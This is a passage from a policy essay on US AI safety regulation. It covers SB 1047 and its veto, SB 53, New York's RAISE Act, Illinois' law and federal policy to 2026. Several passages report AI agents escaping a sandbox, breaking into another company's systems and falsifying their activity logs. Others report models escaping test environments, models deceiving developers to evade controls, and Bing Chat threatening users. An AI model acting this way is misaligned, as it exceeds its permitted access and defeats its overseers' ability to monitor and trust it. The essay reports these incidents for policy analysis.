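The trade association NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups relied much more on the science. They called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used a large AI model to cause mass casualties. They also cited a study that found language models pose no existential threat because they cannot learn new skills independently. Even if that is right, it does not answer the bill's main concern, because a model does not need to learn independently to help someone build a weapon.

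A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) objected to "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". That objection is hard to reconcile with the bill, which by then required only that developers take reasonable care. Meta complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

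Some of the opposition came from groups other than large companies protecting their profits. Mozilla warned in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would harm open-source developers and make AI less safe. Its president told Roll Call that the organisation was not against regulating AI.

### Scientists for and against the bill

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the bill's best-known scientific supporters, made their case with the law professor Lawrence Lessig in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). They accepted that the "exact nature and timing of these risks remain uncertain", but considered the risks probable and serious enough to justify safety testing. They also stressed how little the bill demanded, since it required no licence, let companies assess their own risks, and did not make them strictly liable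 for a catastrophe.

They also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This argument is less persuasive, because a company has to pay auditors and lawyers whether or not a disaster happens.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, was a prominent opponent. In an opinion piece that CalChamber quotes, she called the bill "overly and arbitrarily restrictive" and said its shutdown requirement would hamper students and academic researchers, who depend on models that companies share. Fortune noted that Li also ran World Labs, an AI start-up that had raised $230 million. Her quoted objections concern the bill's effects, so she and Bengio could have agreed about the danger of AI and still disagreed about the bill.

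Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic, thought the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although he was not certain. He attributed the split among experts to the speed of AI progress, which made rules urgent but also meant that methods for reducing AI's risks were still research problems. He concluded that rules should be easy to adapt. The state should require developers to follow some safety process and be honest about it, but largely let them decide its contents until best practice was clearer, perhaps in two or three years.

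### Newsom's veto message

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected several of the opponents' arguments. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and he thought a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act.

His main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, not by how people used them. A smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous yet fall outside the law, while a large model would face strict standards even when it performed basic functions. He also wanted regulation to rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and thought a state law "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

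The complaint about size is stronger against some parts of the bill than others. If a rule only requires paperwork, a mistaken threshold means some companies do it unnecessarily, but a ban on release could do much more damage if it covered the wrong model. Casper and colleagues accept that cost and computing power are poor measures of risk, but think they may be the only practical ones until governments can evaluate models well. If small models can be dangerous too, that is a reason to extend the law to them rather than to exempt large ones.

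The table sorts the objections in six documents, according to how much of each document is about them:

| Document, 2024 | Lack of evidence | Expert disagreement | Cost to innovation | Open models | Federal jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August | Minor, about tests | None | Major | Major | Major |
| Lofgren, 7 August | Major, about danger and tests | None | Major | Major | None |
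| Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August | Major, about danger and tests | Minor | Major | Major | Major |
| OpenAI, 21 August | None | None | Major | Minor | Major |
| NetChoice and others, August | Major, about danger | Minor | Major | Minor | None |
| Newsom, 29 September | Major, about the basis for rules | None | Minor | None | Rejected |

All six documents mention harm to innovation, and lack of evidence is a major theme in four. Expert disagreement itself hardly comes up. Lofgren and Eshoo came closest to citing it, followed by NetChoice and its allies, who mentioned that some academics opposed the bill.

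### The case for a high standard of evidence

The argument over SB 1047 was part of a wider dispute about "evidence-based AI policy". In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li, Arvind Narayanan and 14 other researchers argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". This position is more moderate than demanding proof before any rule, because a cheap or reversible measure needs less evidence than a costly one.

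Those who wanted evidence before regulation called for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 2% chance of building a weapon with the internet and textbooks, and a 2.2% chance with an AI model as well. A rule that completely prevented misuse of the model would only lower the chance to 2%, which might not justify a large sacrifice. If the model raised the chance to 6%, the same rule would remove two-thirds of the danger. An official who knows only that models can answer questions about weapons cannot tell which case applies.

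The researchers also proposed lists of possible risks and policies, and a blueprint matching policies to different conditions. A government with such a blueprint could act quickly once the evidence arrived, instead of only then starting to design a rule.

Research on marginal risk can produce results fairly quickly, as tests of how much AI helps with biological weapons did between the 2024 and 2025 versions of the International AI Safety Report. Under this approach, evidence that AI adds to the danger should strengthen the case for costly rules, and an official who ignored that evidence could no longer claim to be waiting for it.

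Lofgren drew on the same school of thought for her claim about mass casualties, footnoting a paper on open models by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. But Bommasani and the others had reserved the high standard of evidence for highly committal policy, while she applied it to the whole bill except for a few provisions she liked.

### The case for rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is not a fair sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can catch a model making openly prejudiced statements, but models trained to avoid them may still show subtler bias that is harder to detect. And a record of success can mislead people about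 rare disasters, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

A high standard of proof can make this worse. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the document in court. A company that investigates its own product thoroughly may be creating evidence against itself. If the law requires every developer to document risks and lets courts compare developers' records, careful investigation helps a company's legal defence instead of hurting it.

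Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from process regulation, such as a rule that packets must list nutrition facts. They accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing a ban, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 such rules, including registration of models, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a government AI institute. SB 1047 would have introduced about half of these measures in California.

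They also find the proposals of Bommasani and the others too vague, since it is unclear what would count as meeting them. For instance, a large public database had already classified AI risks before the article appeared. Such vague goals could help people who want to delay indefinitely.

Process rules also burden developers, though, and may produce poor evidence. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would tell developers to list every imaginable risk, which would make the lists less useful. It cited research on financial reporting that found that, beyond a certain point, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. Casper and colleagues respond to the complaint about burden by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised the most demanding measures. That does not address the concern about the quality of the evidence, and it raises the question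 of what a law would add. Anthropic had a good answer to that question, which was that some companies had no safety protocol, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from making misleading statements about its protocol or test results.

The two groups disagree less than their language suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also favoured incident reporting and monitoring, but did not say what regulators should do about them. They would probably have applied their high standard of evidence to SB 1047's ban on risky releases, and Casper and colleagues could have agreed that the ban might wait. The harder question is whether liability and mandatory audits are costly enough to need strong evidence first.

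### The charge of undisclosed ties

Casper and colleagues criticised the article by Bommasani and others for unlisted business ties, which they call "conveniently hidden". They name five researchers. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had between them co-founded World Labs, Together AI, Databricks, Anyscale and Probabl. In October 2024, the researchers added a note saying that the article reflected only their personal views.

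A legislator reading the article would have wanted to know about at least two of these ties, because Meta had objected to SB 1047 and Li had campaigned against it. But the article was not simply an industry product. Dawn Song, another of the seventeen, had written a paper on managing extreme AI risks with Bengio, Hinton and one of the critics, David Krueger. Bommasani and Casper had both worked on the International AI Safety Report, and Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani and Song for discussions.

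The two sides seem to have moved closer on process rules since then. Narayanan and the *AI 2027* team signed a joint statement that backed mandatory disclosure and independent audits.

### The feud among advocates of regulation

A month before the veto, Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, blamed part of the trouble on people who wanted regulation. One camp feared future catastrophes, and the other cared about harms AI was already causing, such as surveillance and poor working conditions. Some in the second camp dismissed existential risk as hype, while many in the first treated present harms as trivial. Arnold and Toner argued that the two camps, by attacking each other, were "helping clear the field for tech lobbyists".

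Industry opponents saw less difference between the two sets of concerns. Arnold and Toner cite a venture capitalist's manifesto that listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy".

The letters on SB 1047 give this argument some support, because the bill's opponents used one camp's work against the other camp's bill. Lofgren complained that the bill neglected discrimination, misinformation and job losses. She and Eshoo cited congressional testimony by Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising claims about existential risk, to argue that the bill's assumptions were wrong. As evidence of disagreement within the AI safety field, they cited a paper co-written by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher best known for work on auditing AI for bias and other present harms.

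People can make the same demand for evidence about present harms, so a united movement would still have faced calls for more proof. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, later a US under secretary of state, as saying there had not been "massive evidence" of AI discrimination. Lofgren, by contrast, considered discrimination one of the well-proven harms.

Arnold and Toner suggested that both camps work together on government expertise, better measurement, independent audits, incident tracking, disclosure and liability. SB 1047 already contained versions of the last four, but it still drew the complaint that it addressed the wrong risks. California acted on present harms despite the feud. Roll Call reports that Newsom signed 17 other AI laws that year, on subjects such as deepfakes and data transparency.

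### Whether disagreement caused the veto

Those 17 laws fit the view that scientific dispute holds back regulation. They covered well-documented harms, and Newsom said bills he had signed that month addressed "specific, known risks". But they also placed different demands on companies than SB 1047 did, and none had drawn as much lobbying or attention. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the opposition.

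Anthropic's change of position is a better test because the bill changed while the science hardly did. Anthropic did not support the earlier version. A few weeks later, after legislators had narrowed the state's enforcement powers, it thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Amodei was equally worried about catastrophe before and after the amendments. For Anthropic, at least, the content of the bill mattered more than uncertainty about the risk.

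Most of the other objections would also have applied even if experts had agreed that AI was dangerous. OpenAI would still have preferred federal rules, investors would still have worried about liability, and Newsom could still have objected to regulating models by size. Lofgren could still have complained that the tests were immature, though not that the risks were hypothetical. Only NetChoice and its allies relied so heavily on denying the danger that a consensus would have removed a main part of their case.

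Political pressure is another possible explanation for the veto. OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator all had registered lobbyists working on the bill, according to Fortune. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", KQED reported. After the veto, Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom for siding with "economic growth". Lofgren praised the decision in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) and repeated that AI rules should rest on empirical data. Each read their own argument into the veto, so their praise is poor evidence of what persuaded Newsom.

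The record therefore does not show that expert disagreement caused the veto. The legislature passed the bill despite that disagreement, and Newsom never cited it. The immaturity of AI testing probably counted against the bill, because people on every side brought it up, including supporters such as Amodei. It also gave Newsom a way to reject the bill while agreeing that the danger was real. It is not known what he would have done without pressure from the industry.

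When Newsom announced the veto, he said he would work with Li and other experts on a science-based analysis of frontier models and their risks, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). He signed a narrower law the following year, after they had reported their findings.

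## State laws passed while the dispute continued

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on catastrophic AI risk. Experts still disagreed about how large the risk was, and legislators did not try to settle the question. The laws require developers of frontier AI to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but do not let the states block the release of a dangerous model.

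### The report Newsom commissioned

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked three people to lead a study of how California should govern AI. They were Fei-Fei Li, who had campaigned against the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) presented the group's conclusions the following June. Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, who hold very different views on AI risk, reviewed a draft, though this does not mean they endorsed the report.

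The group acknowledged that "experts disagree on the probability of these risks" and said California would have to govern them anyway. It separated harms with clear evidence, such as scams and privacy violations, from those with unclear but growing evidence, such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control, rather than giving a probability of its own. Some experts thought the second kind of harm was decades away, while others thought it could arrive within months.

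Like Casper and colleagues, the group saw weak evidence as a reason to pass laws that would produce more evidence. It recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report incidents, and that the state protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators. It also argued that evidence includes more than observed harm, since people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode.

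Rules like these provide much more information about current models than about future ones. The group took no position on any particular bill, and none of its eight principles called for the power to stop a release.

### From the report to SB 53

Senator Wiener's next bill, SB 53, originally covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed that version 37 to 0. In July 2025 he added disclosure rules based on the group's recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Senate approved the final bill 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

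Most of the group's recommendations reached the final law in some form. Developers must report incidents and members of the public may do so, as the group had proposed. The group had also told policymakers to focus on marginal risk, and the law accordingly excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere. The law follows the group's advice less closely on outside evaluation. A developer must describe how it uses outside assessors but does not have to hire any, and the law gives independent researchers no safe harbour.

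The table compares the law with the bill Newsom had vetoed, using GovBuddy's *SB 53* for the text of the law:

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Same computing threshold, but most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
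| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one, with few rules on what it says |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | No duty |
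| Incident reports | Required | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees | New protection only for employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
| Cloud companies | Must check their customers | No duty |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

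Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $100 million on computing for a model could have been fined $10 million for a first offence that harmed people or put the public in imminent danger. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to that maximum.

SB 53 had been stronger in the summer. A July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes a version that would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt, and to publish their assessments of risks from models used only inside the company. The committee also proposed yearly outside audits starting in 2030.

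By September legislators had removed the audits, limited most reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that these changes were meant to address "opposition concerns", and cited no new evidence that the risk was smaller. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. Legislators also made a change that did not favour developers, lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 casualties to more than 50.

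### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished its own law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it, and they replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, IAPP reports. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the final maximum for a first violation as $1 million. The final law also omits the outside audits and whistleblower protection included in earlier drafts.

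New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also created an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California legislators had removed a similar power from SB 53, so they would have to pass another law to change whom it covers.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as going a significant step further because developers must hire an independent auditor every year. All three laws use the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, but they differ in other ways:

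| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, with amendments on 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

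The Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is good enough. A company with a vague plan could therefore pass more easily than one that made specific promises.

The laws will cover more models over time even if legislators don't amend them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but that analysts project about 30 will by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

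### How officials and companies explained their positions

California's legislators knew about the scientific dispute. According to the July committee analysis, critics considered the evidence too limited to justify regulation. The analysis quotes Bengio's safety report on the evidence dilemma in response. The committee then passed the bill 10 to 0. Its September analysis acknowledges "considerable disagreement among experts" about the risk from rogue or deceptive AI. In the law's opening findings, legislators wrote only that there was "concern" about catastrophic risks and that developers' voluntary reports were not consistent enough to protect the public.

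The governors emphasised other things when they signed. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker called his state a leader in "setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth", as quoted in JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Hochul's signing memo set out the changes she had negotiated, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

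The industry's opposition became weaker and more divided. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, supported SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed SB 1047, said it would oppose SB 53 unless legislators amended it, while the trade group Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. OpenAI had fought SB 1047, but by 2026 it and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill requiring audits, according to Particle News. Trade groups still objected to the Illinois bill's liability rules, its standards and its effects on open-source work.

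In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, weeks after its own models had got past another company's security and exposed that company's confidential information. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor their models for serious incidents, which it defined narrowly as conduct that could lead to this kind of breach.

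### The first year of SB 53

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, told legislators that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The public learned about it because the two companies chose to disclose it.

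Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the threshold is hard to meet. The three states define a reportable incident identically, and three of the four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to satisfy. They also consider it self-defeating, because officials often need a report before they can tell whether the risk has increased.

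Legislators had added that last condition between July and September 2025. An outside investigation later found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, so the July wording might well have required a report, depending on how officials read the exception for tests. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena note that the evaluation was designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception.

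Incident reports, whistleblower reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The exemptions protect trade secrets and security, but they also prevent the experts who disagree about AI risk from examining much of the evidence that the AI law produces. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary of incidents each year from January 2027, so the number of incident reports it has received is not yet known.

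Companies must publish their safety plans, but the plans can be hard to enforce. *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law*, a February 2026 post on the blog Intelligibberish, described an allegation that OpenAI had broken its own plan by releasing a model it rated as high-risk for cyberattacks. OpenAI disputed that reading of the plan. At a hearing in August, the Assembly committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

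Scott Singer, one of the 2025 report's two lead writers, also led the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026). It calls SB 53 a critical first step but says California needs better information on serious incidents, stronger outside assessment, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research.

### Two readings of the laws

Expert disagreement may have steered legislators towards low-cost measures that most camps could accept. The laws fit this reading well, as they resemble the list of measures that Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team agreed on in November 2025. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative research institute AEI, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point". The Illinois bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to AnIntent, which cites NBC News. Legislators still addressed the most disputed risk,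 since California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control.

A less favourable reading is that the dispute kept out the measures that would matter most if the worried experts are right. If a developer concludes that its new model has a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of that assessment and follow its own safety plan, but the state can't stop the release if the plan allows it. That gap matters little to people who put the risk at 0.12%, but it may be the most important thing about the law to people who put it at 20%, so a compromise on disclosure is not an even compromise between them.

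The second reading describes the laws accurately, but expert disagreement does not explain everything they lack. California's bill lost its audit requirement after industry objected, and the New York law has none either. Illinois then adopted one with no votes against in the House, three months after the 2026 International AI Safety Report had recorded that experts were still split over loss of control. Their disagreement therefore can't have been enough to prevent audits. It may have done more to prevent bans on release, which would do much more harm than audits if the sceptics are right, but companies also had more reason to fight bans.

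Newsom has since moved towards some of the stronger measures. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also signed laws creating a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems. In November his administration recommended state safety standards, mandatory outside testing, emergency shutdown powers, and the power to cap AI that designs its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations are not yet law.

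The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments, but no new agreement among experts. Those incidents show that developers can temporarily lose control of current models, but they do not establish how likely extinction is. Newsom may also have had political reasons, since the same announcement attacks President Trump for leaving regulation to the companies.

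Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident, but nobody can test that now, and he has an interest in defending his own bill. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had urged Newsom to veto the bill, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it. In their 2024 letter, they had called the concerns behind the bill hypothetical. In 2026 Khanna argued that AI is better regulated at the federal level, an objection that does not depend on the evidence about risk.

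## US federal policy on frontier AI in 2025 and 2026

While the states were passing these laws, the federal government first moved away from AI safety rules and then partly back towards them. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, which had imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). By December 2026, although experts were no closer to agreeing about the risk of catastrophe, his administration had used export law to restrict two AI models and had obtained promises of outside audits from six companies.

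### Two arguments against federal rules

Opponents of federal rules could argue that the danger was unproven, or that rules would make the United States lose its lead over China. New evidence of danger would weaken the first argument but not necessarily the second, because someone can accept that a technology is dangerous and still want to have it before a rival does.

In 2025 officials mostly used the second argument. Vice President Vance told the Paris summit in February that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", according to *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025).

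Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called his hearing on 8 May 2025 "Winning the AI Race". He said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations" (Fox Business' *Top AI CEOs to testify at Senate hearing convened by Cruz* (2025)). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) agreed the same day. The trade association NetChoice warned that overreaching rules would give "an advantage to global competitors".

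In 2024 NetChoice opposed California's SB 1047 partly by calling the harms the bill targeted "entirely theoretical". Its later shift in emphasis to competition is weak evidence that the group opposed regulation for other reasons and chose whichever argument suited the occasion, because a statement about a hearing on winning the AI race would naturally discuss competition.

OpenAI's comments on the administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every policy the company wanted, including looser copyright rules on training data. That count comes from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which argues that companies exaggerate the race for their own benefit. Transformer also has an interest in the debate, since its main backer is the AI safety funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

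China's AI rules also served as a warning against regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, quotes the head of DeepMedia AI urging senators not to adopt rules like China's. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that American rules would let an unregulated China pull ahead.

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, came closest to appealing to unsettled science when he called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. He thought the question had been settled against the people worried about AGI, and was not arguing that officials should wait because experts disagreed.

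Beliefs about AGI did seem to affect one policy, the limits on selling advanced chips to China. Biden's officials restricted these sales partly because they thought the first country to build AGI might gain a permanent advantage. Spreading American technology as widely as possible makes more sense for an official who does not expect AGI soon, and several Trump advisers favoured that approach. So did the chip maker Nvidia, which stood to gain from the sales.

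### The attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The clause was a small part of a very large bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

Supporters of the freeze said that companies could not follow fifty different sets of rules and that China would benefit from the confusion. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its head warned that a "patchwork" of state laws would let China "surge ahead". These arguments did not depend on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and neither did many of the objections, since senators and state officials were also defending the powers of the states and their laws on child safety and artists' voices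 and likenesses.

In a *New York Times* article in June 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation far too blunt, because AI was changing so fast that nobody could foresee what rules it would need. He proposed that the federal government require developers to publish how they test their models and reduce the risks. Casper and colleagues had made the same case for process regulation in February. Anthropic already published such information, so it would have lost less from the requirement than some competitors.

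Later in 2025, supporters tried and failed to put a similar provision into the annual defence bill. In an executive order on 11 December, Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states' broadband funding. A president can't repeal a state law by order, although *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes this one as banning state regulation. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed its own law the following summer.

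The dispute was still going on in late November 2026, when Everything-PR's *Who Is Lobbying on AI Regulation, and What They Actually Want* (2026) described federal override as the central question for AI lobbyists. The industry was divided. Anthropic was paying for campaigns for safety rules, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was backing the side that wanted to override the states. Spending on AI lobbying had reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026).

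### Studies that count the arguments

Quotations like these can mislead, because a writer chooses which to include. Two groups of researchers have instead sorted large numbers of documents by the arguments or evidence in them.

Birhane and colleagues read 100 news articles about AI, most of them Reuters stories from around the international AI summits of 2023 to 2025. They found that 49 of the articles contained at least one argument used to justify industry influence over regulation. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, complaints about red tape in 15, and competitiveness in 12. Appeals to national interest, such as the fear of losing the AI race, ranked third. The argument that rules should wait until the technology matures, which is the closest to an appeal to unsettled science, was rare.

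That result supports the view that opponents rely mainly on arguments about cost and competition. However, the researchers counted attempts to play down AI's risks as a tactic rather than as one of these arguments, so the percentages would leave out some claims that the danger is unproven. The articles covered Europe as well as the United States, and the researchers chose 25 of them because they were about industry influence.

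Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined what people submit when US agencies ask for comments on AI policy. They used a language model to find the citations in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information. They then compared groups, adjusting for the length of each comment:

| Who commented | Citations, relative to businesses |
|---|---|
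| Individuals | 0.6 times as many |
| Businesses | 1 (about four in a comment of typical length) |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times |
| Universities | 2.4 times |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues say the low number of citations from companies "conflicts deeply" with the companies' calls for evidence-based policy, and consider those calls a potential delaying tactic.

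The counts are informative, but they do not fully support the conclusion about delay. The study did not record whether a comment supported or opposed a rule, or whether it asked the agency to wait for more evidence. A company that thinks the burden of proof falls on the regulator can consistently demand evidence without supplying any. Companies may also describe their own systems without citing anything. The researchers removed reports attached to comments, so the counts would miss some of the evidence from any group that preferred to attach its research.

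Tran and colleagues also mention an earlier study of the scientific papers that congressional committees and think tanks cite, which found that only 5% were cited by both political sides. If the same is true of AI research, a new finding may reach mainly the officials who already agree with it.

### From Mythos to the June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but thought the practical gain in finding new flaws was unclear.

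Federal policy changed quickly after that. The main measures were:

| Date in 2026 | Measure | What it asked of developers | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners get them | No |
| 12 June | Export-control directive to Anthropic | Obtain a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Yes, until 30 June |
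| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Set up internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by company boards | No |
| 3 December | Deadlines under the accord | Form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with standards for controls and board reviews due in January | No |

Trump called off the signing of the executive order on 21 May, after the White House had already invited AI executives to the ceremony (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). He said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (Binary Breakaway 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). Lennett calls the abandoned draft nearly identical to the final order, but they differed in at least one important way. The draft asked for government access to frontier models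 90 days before release, while the final version asked for up to 30 days (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*).

The order does impose duties on federal agencies, which had 30 days to start strengthening their own computer defences and to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could share information about software flaws and fix them. They had 60 days to design a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

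This procedure doesn't require experts to agree on a threshold. It can work for hacking because testers can see whether a model breaks into a system. But since the test is classified, outside researchers can't check whether the threshold is sensible.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* rules out its use to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Even so, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) considers the order a marked change from Trump's largely hands-off approach.

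### The export-control directive

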